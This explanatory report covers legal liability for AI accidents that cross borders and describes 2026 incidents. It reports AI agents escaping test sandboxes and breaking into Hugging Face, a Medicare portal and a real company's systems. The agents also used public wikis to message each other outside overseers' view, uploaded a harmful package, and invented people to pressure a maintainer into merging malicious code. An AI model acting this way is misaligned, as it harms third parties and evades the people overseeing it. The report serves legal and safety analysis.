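# AI accidents that cross borders and who is liable for them

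## What does it mean for an AI accident to cross a border, and who could be made to pay?

A cross-border AI accident happens when an AI system built or run in one country harms people in another without anyone intending it. In the spring of 2026, for example, agents from the US company OpenAI took over a German-language wiki for programmers and turned it into a message board, as Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. (An agent is an AI model that completes tasks by taking actions itself, such as running code or using websites.) The wiki's operator spent hours cleaning up, according to Satter and Seetharaman in *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*. Whether anybody owes the operator money for those hours depends on several bodies of law that developed separately, mostly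 to deal with other kinds of harm.

### Accident and misuse

An AI accident is harm that an AI system causes by acting in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended. The developer is the organisation that trains the model, and the user is often a deployer, meaning an organisation or person that puts the system to work. The wiki case fits this definition. Sydney Von Arx, one of the researchers who found the messages, thought it "extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted them to do this". OpenAI classed the episode as misalignment, meaning an AI system's failure to follow human intentions, according to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*.

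In deliberate misuse, a person uses an AI system to cause harm on purpose, as when a thief directs an agent to empty bank accounts abroad, and the main legal difficulty is catching that person. In an accident, nobody intended the harm, so rules that depend on intent, including much of criminal law, are of little use. Courts must instead decide whether somebody was careless, or whether somebody should pay when a risk leads to harm even if they were careful.

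Some cases are close to the line between accidents and deliberate harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI wanted the agents to attack something, but not Hugging Face, so the break-in still counts as an accident. An outsider might also plant hidden instructions on a web page that cause somebody else's agent to do damage. This is an accident for the developer and the user, since neither wanted that result, but the victim could also pursue the outsider. A developer can still be careless without intending harm. If its agents escape from one test and it runs the next test in the same way, it will struggle to argue that a second escape was bad luck.

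### Where the accident happened

Harm is transboundary when it originates in one state, which lawyers call the state of origin, and people suffer it in another, the affected state. These terms work well for a factory whose smoke damages crops across a border, but less well for software.

Suppose a developer in California trains a model, and a bookkeeping firm in Singapore uses it to run an agent on rented servers in Ireland. One of the firm's clients is a clinic in Kenya that keeps its patients' records in a data centre in Germany. The agent runs short of storage space and deletes the records. The affected state could be Germany, where the files are lost, or Kenya, where the clinic has to turn patients away. The state of origin could be the United States, where the developer made its training choices, Singapore, where the firm gave the agent its instructions, or Ireland, where the computation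 ran. That makes six possible pairs of states, and lawyers for the two sides are unlikely to choose the same one.

Real cases are also hard to tie to particular countries. The wiki that OpenAI's agents took over is German only in its language, and Helmut Leitner, who hosts it, lives in Austria. Much of the agents' traffic came from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, which has data centres in many countries.

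*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) uses a broader definition, which counts as cross-border any AI harm whose impacts, scale or chain of causes extends beyond one state. One of its examples is a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from a US company and gives patients false health information. The patient and the firm are in the same country, so the patient can sue the firm at home without dealing with foreign law. The case becomes cross-border in practice only if the patient turns to the US company, because the firm cannot pay or because the fault lay in the model. Tran notes that it is unsettled whether such an upstream supplier owes anything.

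Tran also argues that AI differs in this respect from earlier internet services. A cloud provider is one identifiable company with contracts and data centres, but many firms in many countries adapt the same AI model, so one flaw can appear in hospitals, banks and ministries at once. The contrast is strongest for models that anyone can download. A company that keeps its model on its own servers and rents out access looks much like a cloud provider, and a victim can at least identify it.

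### Who might pay

An AI agent cannot pay, because it owns nothing and no court treats it as a person. Leitner made the moral version of this point when he told Reuters that responsibility lies with "the people and organizations behind it". Stan (2026), in *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?*, wrote that nobody is quite sure of the answer when an agent breaks into a company without a human telling it to. The uncertainty is narrower than that sounds, because the law has long made people pay for harm done by their dogs and machines. It is still unclear which of several organisations would be liable as an owner is, and on what conditions.

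The developer is the obvious candidate to pay, since it trained the model and usually knows most about its flaws. It is the only apparent candidate when the accident happens during its own testing, as with the wiki, because there is no customer and the developer is also the deployer. Once a model is on the market, the deployer could also be made to pay, because it chose the task, gave the agent its passwords and could have supervised it. The developer will say the deployer gave the agent too much freedom, and the deployer will say the product it bought did not behave as described.

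Two other companies are less directly involved, the contractor and the cloud host. Developers hire contractors to build or run tests, and if an agent escapes because a contractor left a test environment open to the internet, the contractor's carelessness contributed to the accident. The contract between contractor and developer may settle which of them ultimately bears the loss, but it does not bind a victim who never signed it. The cloud host, which owns the machines the agent ran on, will argue that it rents out computers and has no say in what customers do with them. That is a good argument unless the host ignored a warning.

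An insurer pays only if one of these companies bought a policy, and only for what the policy covers. Tran reports that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, is among those developing cover for AI risks. Insurance increases the money available to compensate victims but doesn't determine who is at fault, and it helps victims less in countries where little insurance is sold.

Finally, a state may owe money because one of its ministries ran the agent, or because it failed to restrain a company on its territory. It may also choose to pay when it owes nothing, as the US government did in 1957 when it agreed to help cover damage from nuclear power station accidents beyond what private insurance would pay.

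### Three routes to payment

*A victim sues a company.* A victim who wins gets compensation, which is money meant to put them in the position they would have been in without the accident. In most countries the victim must ordinarily prove negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. For example, a shopkeeper who mops the floor and puts up no warning sign is negligent towards a customer who slips. Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove negligence. In many places the owner of a dog that bites a visitor must pay even if the dog had never bitten anyone and the owner had done everything sensible to control it.

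The difference matters more with AI than with wet floors. Anyone can see a wet floor, but the evidence of how a developer trained and tested a model is on the developer's computers, and even the developer may not be able to explain why the model did what it did. Tran reports that scholars widely support compensation without proof of fault for this reason. The usual objection is that strict liability makes a careful company pay as much for an accident as a careless one. Its defenders answer that the careful company will have fewer accidents to pay for.

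When the victim and the company are in different countries, a court has to settle two questions before it considers fault. If a cyclist in Amsterdam knocks down a tourist from Toronto and she sues at home, the court must decide whether it has the power to hear her claim, which is called jurisdiction. It must also decide which country's law to use, which is called applicable law, and a Canadian judge can end up applying Dutch law. Courts commonly look to the law of the place where the injury happened. That place is easy to identify in the cyclist's case, but not in the case of the Kenyan clinic with its files in Germany.

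*A regulator in the affected state penalises the company.* The usual result is a fine, sometimes with an order to change or stop something. The money goes into public funds rather than to the victims, although the regulator's findings may help a victim who later sues. The regulator investigates at its own expense, and it can act even when each victim has lost too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile, such as a few hours spent cleaning up a wiki. Nolan reported that OpenAI sent the European Commission an incident report about the wiki. Officials decide whether a penalty follows, and the wiki's operator has no say in it.

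*One state claims against another.* This route rests on state responsibility, a state's duty to answer for breaches of international law. Under the UN's *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations. If police officers arrest a foreign tourist and refuse to let her contact her consulate, their state has broken a treaty obligation and must answer to hers. If a pickpocket robs her, the theft is not attributable to the state.

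Attribution, in this legal sense, means treating conduct as a state's own. In computer security, the same word means finding out who was behind an incident, which is better called tracing. Investigators may trace an AI agent to a particular company beyond doubt and still have no ground for attributing the agent's conduct to the country where the company has its offices.

Most AI developers are private companies, so a claim against their home state will usually have to rest on what that state failed to do. The standard is due diligence, the duty to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. A homeowner with an old tree beside the fence meets such a duty by having an expert inspect it and cutting the rotten branches, even if a storm later brings the tree down on the neighbour's shed. Due diligence resembles the care that negligence law expects of private people, but states owe it to other states.

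A state that wins its claim is owed reparation, which can mean restoring the previous situation, paying compensation, or formally acknowledging the wrong, so it may receive no money. In 2010 the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had failed to inform and consult Argentina properly about pulp mills on the river between them. Because Uruguay had broken only these procedural duties and had not unlawfully polluted the river, the court held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy, as Pemmaraju (2023) recounts in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. Any money goes to the claiming state, and injured citizens depend on their government both to bring the claim and to pass on the proceeds.

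The same accident can open all three routes, and a state can be involved in any of them, since it can also be a victim. News.at's *OpenAI-KI griff auf australische Behördenseite zu* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had got into public and non-public files of the government's health statistics agency. Albanese raised the matter directly with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Such a complaint may get results, but it is not a legal claim, and few other victims could expect to reach Altman.

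### Responsibility for a wrong, liability for a risk

In national law, "liability" covers almost any legal duty to pay, whether or not the person did something wrong. International lawyers often use the word only for harm from activities that no rule forbids, and use "responsibility" for a state's wrongful acts.

The split goes back to the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts that drafts rules for the United Nations. From 1955 the commission worked on what happens when a state breaks international law. Its members came to see that this left out harm from lawful activities. A nuclear power station or a rocket launch can seriously damage a neighbouring country even if it is lawful and useful and the people in charge take every proper precaution. Since nobody has broken a rule, nobody is responsible, and the neighbours are left with the loss. In 1978 the commission therefore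 made liability for lawful activities a separate subject. Pemmaraju, who later led this work, quotes the view of Roberto Ago, the commission's rapporteur on state responsibility, that responsibility for risk had an "entirely different basis".

The separation was attractive partly because it let states regulate a dangerous activity without banning it. A state could accept that victims abroad must be compensated without admitting wrongdoing each time. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first rapporteur on liability, thought the separation would also be useful where the rules about what is wrongful are still forming or are too intricate to apply easily to a disputed case. He had in mind areas such as outer space and the deep ocean. AI in 2026 fits this description fairly well, because states have not agreed how closely a government must supervise a company that tests agents on its territory.

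The commission found it much harder to say who should pay. Its drafters wrote in a UN-published commentary that the victim "should not be left to bear the entire loss", which leaves open who bears the rest. Julio Barbosa, who succeeded Quentin-Baxter, at first proposed that the state of origin should be strictly liable. Opponents replied that it made no sense to hold a state liable for something it was entitled to allow. By the mid-1990s Barbosa was instead proposing that the state be held responsible for failing in its due diligence, and that the operator of the activity pay for the harm itself, without proof of wrongdoing.

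Developing countries had another objection, prompted by the 1984 Bhopal disaster, when gas escaped from a chemical plant in India that the US company Union Carbide controlled. They asked why a state should answer for dangers that a foreign corporation manages and the state cannot assess. For AI, this objection is weak in the case of the United States, where the leading developers are based and the government can find out what they do. It is much stronger for a country that only hosts the servers, like Ireland in the clinic example.

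Making the operator pay only helps if it is clear who the operator is. The commission's *2006 Draft Principles on the Allocation of Loss* (2006), in the Centre for International Law's text, define the operator as whoever is in "command or control of the activity" when the incident occurs. The principles do not bind states, but the definition is sensible, and it easily identifies the operator of a power station. For an agent in a developer's own test, it points to the developer. For an agent at work in a customer's office, it probably points to the customer, though the developer may still be able to switch the model off remotely. If anybody can download the model, its developer has given up control altogether, and the person who does have control may be anonymous, unable to pay, or both.

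## How has harm from AI systems crossed borders so far?

In almost every known AI accident that crossed a border in 2026, an agent in a data centre sent requests over the internet to somebody else's computer, which carried them out. Harm can also travel through a software package, a cloud service that many firms share, a single model used in many countries, or a physical product. Ordinary software has already caused billions of dollars in losses through some of these routes. The AI accidents of 2026 cost far less, partly because of what the agents were looking for and partly because of luck.

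### Five routes across a border

An AI agent can cause harm abroad by acting over the internet. Websites answer foreign requests as readily as local ones, and the country where an agent finds a fact or file rarely matters to its task. Suppose a traveller in Denver asks an agent to watch for a free room at a guesthouse in Portugal, and the agent checks the booking page forty times a second until the page stops working. The guesthouse loses a weekend's bookings, although the traveller meant no harm. An agent acting this way reaches its victims one at a time, but a developer can run thousands of agents at once.

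Programmers rarely write all their code themselves. They download ready-made pieces, called packages, from public registries, and their computers often fetch packages without anyone watching. Whoever adds harmful code to a package reaches every computer that installs it. They don't choose the victims and may never learn who they are.

Thousands of firms store their data and run their programs on computers rented from a few cloud providers. When one provider fails or somebody breaks into it, customers in many countries are harmed at the same time. Some of them may not know they depend on the provider, because they bought a service from a firm that rents from it.

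A faulty model can cause harm in many countries without anything crossing a border on the day of the accident, because firms in each country already use it. For example, a model that drafts prescriptions might misread the decimal comma, so that 2,5 milligrams becomes 25. Clinics using it in Germany, Brazil and Indonesia, where people write decimals with a comma, would get the same error in the same week. Testers in the United States, who write 2.5, might never see it.

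Harm can also cross borders through a defective physical product. A car or robot arrives by ship, passes through customs and has an importer, so harm travels more slowly by this route and leaves more paperwork. Software on Boeing's American-built 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down after a faulty sensor reading, and crashes in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019 killed 346 people. That software was conventional rather than AI, but a fault in an AI system that steers a car would reach foreign roads in the same way. Many cars now receive software updates over the internet, so a car can acquire a new fault years after it clears customs.

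### What ordinary software has cost

On 19 July 2024 the US security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Falcon, a program that protects Windows computers from attack. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already crashed 8.5 million computers, less than 1% of those running Windows. Many of them belonged to airlines, banks, hospitals and broadcasters, and airlines around the world cancelled more than 5,000 flights that day. Because the crashed computers could not start properly, most could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair many by hand.

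Parametrix, an insurer that specialises in cloud outages, estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. The estimate omits smaller US firms and all victims outside the United States, so the total must have been higher, though nobody knows by how much.

Like CrowdStrike's faulty update, the NotPetya malware spread through software that people trusted, but it was a deliberate attack. On 27 June 2017, attackers used the update system of M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes, to distribute code that made computers unusable. The code spread from the Ukrainian offices of foreign companies into their networks elsewhere. In *Wired* in 2018, the journalist Andy Greenberg traced the infection of the Danish shipping company Maersk to one computer in its Odesa office. The US and British governments later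 blamed the Russian military for the attack.

Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days and estimated its loss at $250 million to $300 million. The US drug maker Merck lost about $870 million, and the delivery company FedEx lost about $400 million through its European subsidiary TNT Express. The White House estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

NotPetya was misuse, not an accident, but that made little difference to Maersk, since the attackers seem to have been aiming at Ukraine. The size of the losses from NotPetya and the CrowdStrike outage depended mostly on how many computers automatically ran the same code, and on who relied on those computers. The fault itself can be trivial, as in CrowdStrike's case, where it was a mismatch in a small file.

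### The wikis and related sites, May to July 2026

DseWiki, a wiki hosted from Austria that OpenAI's agents took over, is the clearest foreign victim in the 2026 cases. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* that the agents were working on timed research questions, such as looking up wages in US census data, and used the wiki to pass answers to each other.

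Counts of their messages differ. Seetharaman and Satter reported more than 15,000 edits on DseWiki. According to Cornelißen, the researchers who found the messages counted about 18,000 posts on six wikis between 11 May and 2 July. AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026), which also reported that the EU was looking into the case, gave 18,000 as the number for DseWiki alone, probably mistaking the six-wiki total for the DseWiki count. The researchers' published data contains 14,666 edits, 13,403 of them on DseWiki.

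The agents created roughly 4,600 pages, while the wiki's human users had written 2,640 since 2001. A moderator deleted pages by hand every evening for weeks, removing about 100 a day at best while some 400 new ones appeared daily. The agents replaced the front page with lists of links nine times, and somebody restored it each time. Since 4 September only people with a password from the wiki's host, Helmut Leitner, can edit it, which ended 25 years of open editing. Fortune (2026) described the site as largely dormant, so few readers can have lost the use of it, but the end of open editing is a lasting loss that would not appear on any invoice.

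On the day of the disclosure, Willison (2026) wrote in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that there were already hints of other affected wikis. Within five days, the investigators who spoke to Satter and Seetharaman had each counted more than ten new sites. One counted 18, and the group that had found DseWiki counted 23. Reuters could not check each claim.

Some of these sites were outside the United States, though it is unclear what their owners lost. Two were the personal websites of Polish tech workers, who did not respond to Reuters and whose servers may not be in Poland. Another was a link-shortening service at the University of Toronto in Canada, and the university said it was looking into the matter. Leitner hosts six of the affected wikis.

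The agents left only small traces on most sites. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reported that they made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a US high school teacher and posted more than 100 messages on text-sharing sites. They requested a single news page at Vanderbilt University in Tennessee tens of thousands of times. They also used other people's access keys to download public crime statistics from the FBI. The keys' owners may have been harmed more than the FBI, because one key ended up in a public log.

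### The Australian government and Wikimedia

Another OpenAI agent reached four Australian government systems on 18 June, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). The best-known was the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent had been researching public spending on medicines. It got past repeated blocks and wrote files to an internal server, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

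Australia learned of this 84 days later. OpenAI said that it found the activity in mid-August while reviewing older tests and training runs. On 10 September it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff read the email the next day and told the country's cyber security agency on 15 September. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its first findings sooner. There is no known loss from the delay, but for nearly three months the agency could not have known that it needed to check its files or close a security gap.

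The Wikimedia Foundation, the California nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, announced in October that agents it believed to be OpenAI's had made unapproved edits to its wikis. Greig (2026) reported in *Wikimedia Foundation* that the agents had also tried and failed to misuse a note-taking tool the foundation hosts. The foundation found no evidence that anybody had compromised its systems or data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

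The more serious possibility concerns Wikidata, the free database of facts that Wikipedia draws on. Agents sent hundreds of thousands of queries to its public search service, and the Wikimedia Foundation said that this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), citing Wikimedia's log, reported that half of outside queries timed out and that six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. OpenAI and Wikimedia are both in California, but researchers and librarians in many countries use the service, so if the agents did help cause the outage, they affected people abroad. Nobody has shown how much the agents contributed to the outage, and a court would want to know that before awarding damages.

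### Hugging Face, July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face did the most damage to a single company. It followed two months of warnings inside OpenAI, according to a technical report by OpenAI. In May, agents in training got onto the internet through an internal server meant to supply them only with software packages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about agents in a hacking test, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, OpenAI took the server offline after finding that agents had gained full control of it. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

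Between 11 and 13 July the agents entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its customers. They ran their own code on 41 of the machines that process datasets and took complete control of at least one machine. They obtained passwords, keys and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face the next day and informed the public on 21 July.

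By then Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, but it did not know whose agents were responsible. The company wrote that it had found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and that the software it publishes was clean. It rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its keys and brought in outside specialists. It gave no figure for the cost.

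Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York and a large office in Paris, and people all over Europe use its site. It is not established whether its European operations or users were harmed. On 16 July the company was still assessing whether any customer or partner data had been affected, and it mentioned no country. OpenAI listed the systems its agents had reached but not where they were. The agents also collected the login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, and OpenAI did not say where those people live. The only effect on European users that the July statement supports is minor. Hugging Face advised everyone with an account to replace their access keys and review their recent activity, which takes a few minutes for one person and perhaps a working day for a company with many automated systems.

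The agents also used other companies' services. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* reported that they had run code on a poorly protected test system belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a US firm that rents out computing power. Modal said its own platform was not compromised, but did not name the customer or say where it was based. OpenAI counted four accounts on four services in all. A nonprofit has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

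### Anthropic's three incidents

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic, a rival US developer, to review 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions told the model that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test.

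In one incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real one. Over four runs, Opus 4.7 entered the real company's systems, took passwords and keys, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it realised that the company was real and carried on. Anthropic considers this the most serious of the three incidents.

In another incident, the model Mythos 5 uploaded a harmful software package to a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour until the registry's security systems removed it. In that hour, 15 real computers downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malware, and the model used keys from that computer to get further into the company's systems. The model had no information about the company when it uploaded the package.

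In the remaining incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's web application. It stopped by itself after identifying the target as real.

Anthropic did not name the three organisations or say which countries they and the 15 computers were in. All of them may have been in the United States, in which case nothing crossed a border except perhaps some of the scans. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first had noticed nothing. If a foreign company was among the victims, it learned of a possible claim only because Anthropic chose to investigate and contact it.

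Cai reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* that another faulty set-up by the contractor Irregular had accidentally given OpenAI's agents internet access.

### The British tests, Kimi K3 and Meta

In the British case, a government ran the agents through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests AI models for the state. In late July, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times across seven models. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

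In the worst incident, the agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, which volunteers develop in public. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it on an isolated system, where it could do no damage. AISI found no resulting harm, though it conceded that a few actions had limited effects and that several cases came close to causing harm. It stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem.

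AISI did not name the project in its summary or say where the maintainer lives, but the case still involved more than one country. AISI, a British agency, ran American models, which acted on GitHub, an American site where programmers around the world share code. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached users in any country.

An incident with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, involved three countries. Frontier Security, a US research firm, was testing the model in an environment that AISI had built when the model got around the restrictions and reached information outside, according to Reuters' *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment*. Reuters did not report any harm, but the case shows that this behaviour is not limited to American models. Frontier Security also warned that others could misuse the same ability because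 Kimi K3 is publicly available.

Reuters also listed Meta, the US company that owns Facebook, among the firms that had recently reported similar incidents. It gave no details, so it is unclear from the report whether anyone outside the company was harmed.

### How small the losses are, and what could make them larger

Nobody has shown that any of the 2026 accidents injured a person or destroyed anything of great value. The proven losses are mostly working time. Cornelißen's account of DseWiki allows a rough guess at the scale. If the moderator spent three hours every evening for a month, the loss was 90 hours, or €4,500 at €50 an hour. Hugging Face must have spent far more, but an intrusion that ended within days is an ordinary setback for a company of its size. CrowdStrike's update cost large US companies about a million times the wiki estimate.

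Few of the cases are clearly transboundary. Only DseWiki and the Australian portal involve both an identified victim outside the United States and a harm that someone has described. The Canadian and Polish sites may also qualify if their owners say what happened.

The losses stayed small partly because the agents were trying to get answers to test questions, and taking money or causing destruction would not have helped. Cautious people also stopped some of the worst attempts, as when the maintainer refused the code. Developers add that their tests run without protections that ordinary customers get. Anthropic, for instance, believes the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

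That is a fair point about the hacking tests, but it is less reassuring about the wiki and the Medicare portal, where the agents were doing the sort of research that a customer might ask for. Accidents happen in ordinary use too. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026), the country's cyber security agency, drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also took another customer off a waiting list and could not undo this. The user had approved neither step. The harm was minor, and it would be transboundary only if the assistant's developer was abroad, but the same assistant could as easily have been booking hospital appointments.

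Agents that act directly on other people's websites will probably keep causing many small losses, because each site is a separate target. Software packages could cause much larger losses. Only 15 computers ran the package that Claude uploaded, but it was new and hardly anyone had a reason to install it. A harmful change to a popular package would reach far more computers within the same hour, as NotPetya did through M.E.Doc.

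A break-in at a shared service could do even more harm when the service distributes AI models. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents in the July break-in had altered the public models on its site. If they had changed a popular one, companies in many countries might have downloaded it and built products on it before anybody noticed. There is no evidence that the agents tried to do this, and it would not have helped them with their test.

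A model can also carry a fault across borders without a break-in, and this route may do the most damage in the long run because the harm is hard to see. When CrowdStrike's update crashed airport screens, the failure was obvious. A model that gives slightly wrong doses or turns down good loan applicants harms people one by one, and each of them may blame a local doctor or bank. Physical products can kill more people in a single accident, but regulators know roughly where the aircraft and cars are, and they grounded the 737 MAX within days of the second crash.

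How quickly a developer can stop harm from its model depends on where the model runs. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can switch every customer back to an earlier version within the hour. Hugging Face analysed the July intrusion by running GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on Hugging Face's own machines. If GLM-5.2 turned out to have a dangerous fault, its developer could publish a corrected version, but the faulty one would stay on those machines until Hugging Face replaced it.

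## How can anyone show whose AI system caused the harm?

When Hugging Face announced the July break-in, it had a log of more than 17,000 events and had reconstructed the intrusion within hours. It knew how the agents had got in and which credentials they had touched. But it did not know whether the agents ran on a commercial model or one that anybody can download, and it named no suspect.

Tracing an AI accident means finding out which machine acted, which model was running on it and which organisation ran the model. Whether the law accepts the evidence as proof is a separate matter. Suppose a pharmacy in Lisbon discovers that something cancelled 300 of its orders overnight. Its website log contains an IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, which belongs to a data centre in Ohio. The cloud company there knows which customer rented the machine, but it will rarely tell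 a stranger without a court order. The customer is a software firm that runs agents for hundreds of shops, using models from several developers. The pharmacy can find the machine in minutes, but it may need a year to identify the model and the organisation that ran it.

Tracing harm to a particular machine can still point to the wrong party. OpenAI's technical report describes how its agents used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed, sent traffic through a Modal customer's system and made a public screenshot service return data to them as an image. An investigator who stopped at the account names or the nearest machine would have accused someone uninvolved.

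### How the 2026 incidents came to light

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion within days because it used AI to sort its security alerts. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later an alert inside OpenAI flagged odd activity in its research systems, but staff did not connect it to the intrusion. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in somebody's account on another service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intruder took them. It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly identified its own models as the source of the intrusion.

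This is the best tracing evidence of the year because two companies found the same things separately. The tracing also involved some luck. The alarm of 19 July concerned agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, but without it Hugging Face would have had to work outwards from the server name.

The wiki's moderator noticed the agents' edits on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. In late August a group of researchers found the site by searching for places where agents might leave messages. Willison recounts that they asked Kimi K3 which kinds of software let a visitor change a page just by opening a specially written link, since an agent allowed only to read the web could still write there. Its answers included early wikis.

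The researchers told Seetharaman and Satter that the edits came at superhuman speed and dealt with the kind of technical question developers use to test models. About half the accounts had names suggesting a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". Public server logs also pointed to Azure, which OpenAI sometimes uses. Nolan reports that the activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities tied to known OpenAI web addresses.

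Other investigators then searched for the same usernames and text strings elsewhere. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* reported that Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent German researcher, gave the published data to his own agent and was sharing more sites within hours. Volunteers could read what the agents had posted but could not see who was running them, and had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

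Anthropic found its three incidents in its own records. It began its review on 23 July, had identified all of them by the next day and started notifying the victims on 27 July. The first two it reached had not noticed anything, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its findings. The registry that removed Claude's harmful package could have learned little about who was responsible, because Claude had opened its account there with a free email address.

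| Incident | Began | Who noticed, and when | Evidence of who ran the agents | Time until the victim could know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Matching credentials, server name and storage account | 9 days |
| DseWiki | 24 May | Moderator, 2 June, as spam; researchers, late August | Usernames, cloud addresses, visits from OpenAI | 103 days, when the researchers published |
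| Medicare portal | 18 June | OpenAI, mid-August | OpenAI's records of tests and training | 84 days |
| Anthropic's three victims | April at the earliest | Anthropic, by 24 July | Transcripts of the test runs | At least 88 days for the earliest |

The delay is shortest for the victim with a security team. A volunteer who runs an old wiki has no such team, and will usually learn who was responsible only if the developer admits it or outsiders look into it.

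### What outsiders can see and what the developer holds

The evidence from the wiki was circumstantial. Anybody can call an account "OpenAIResearcher", and Azure has many customers besides OpenAI. Staff might visit a strange website because they had heard about it, not because their agents were using it. Matching text became weaker evidence once the researchers had published their data, because a prankster could then copy the agents' phrases onto another site.

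The clues were much stronger together, since an innocent explanation would have to account for all of them. Even so, Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that the researchers considered some of their conclusions educated guesses, including that the agents were OpenAI's. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents were its own.

Evidence of who caused the harm can also be forged. In February 2018, malware disrupted the computers of the Winter Olympics in South Korea, and parts of its code resembled the work of North Korean hackers. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky showed that someone had planted the resemblance, and the US government later charged Russian officers with the attack. An AI accident involves no attacker trying to frame someone, but a malicious user with a downloaded model could easily give his agents another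 company's name.

The developer has the records that would show whose system caused the harm. They include which version of the model ran, what instructions it received, what commands it issued and often what reasoning it wrote down. Anthropic could tell from its records that Opus 4.7 had recognised a real company and carried on, which no victim could have learned from its own computers. The records are also relevant to negligence because they can show when staff received a warning and what they did about it.

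Outsiders therefore depend on records held by a company that may have to pay if those records are damaging enough. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has left the company, was asking for a detailed transcript of the Hugging Face incident three days after OpenAI admitted its role. Courts in some countries can order a defendant to hand over records, and the EU's new product liability rules also allow this, but a claimant must first know whom to sue. The problem is worse when a company searches its logs and reports that the agents were not its own, because outsiders can't check whether this is true.

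### How governments trace cyber operations

Governments have been tracing foreign hackers for decades, using methods that private victims don't have. Their agencies compare the code and servers used in different attacks, intercept communications and sometimes break into the attackers' networks. Dutch media reported in 2018 that the country's intelligence service had broken into a Russian hacking group's network and used a security camera in the corridor to watch people arrive.

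On 15 February 2018, almost eight months after the NotPetya malware struck, the British government announced that the Russian military was responsible. Its National Cyber Security Centre said the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible, which in British intelligence usage leaves only a small chance of error. The White House accused the Russian military on the same day, and Denmark, Canada, Australia and New Zealand blamed Russia at about that time. The statements were short and contained no technical evidence that outsiders could test. Russia denied the accusation.

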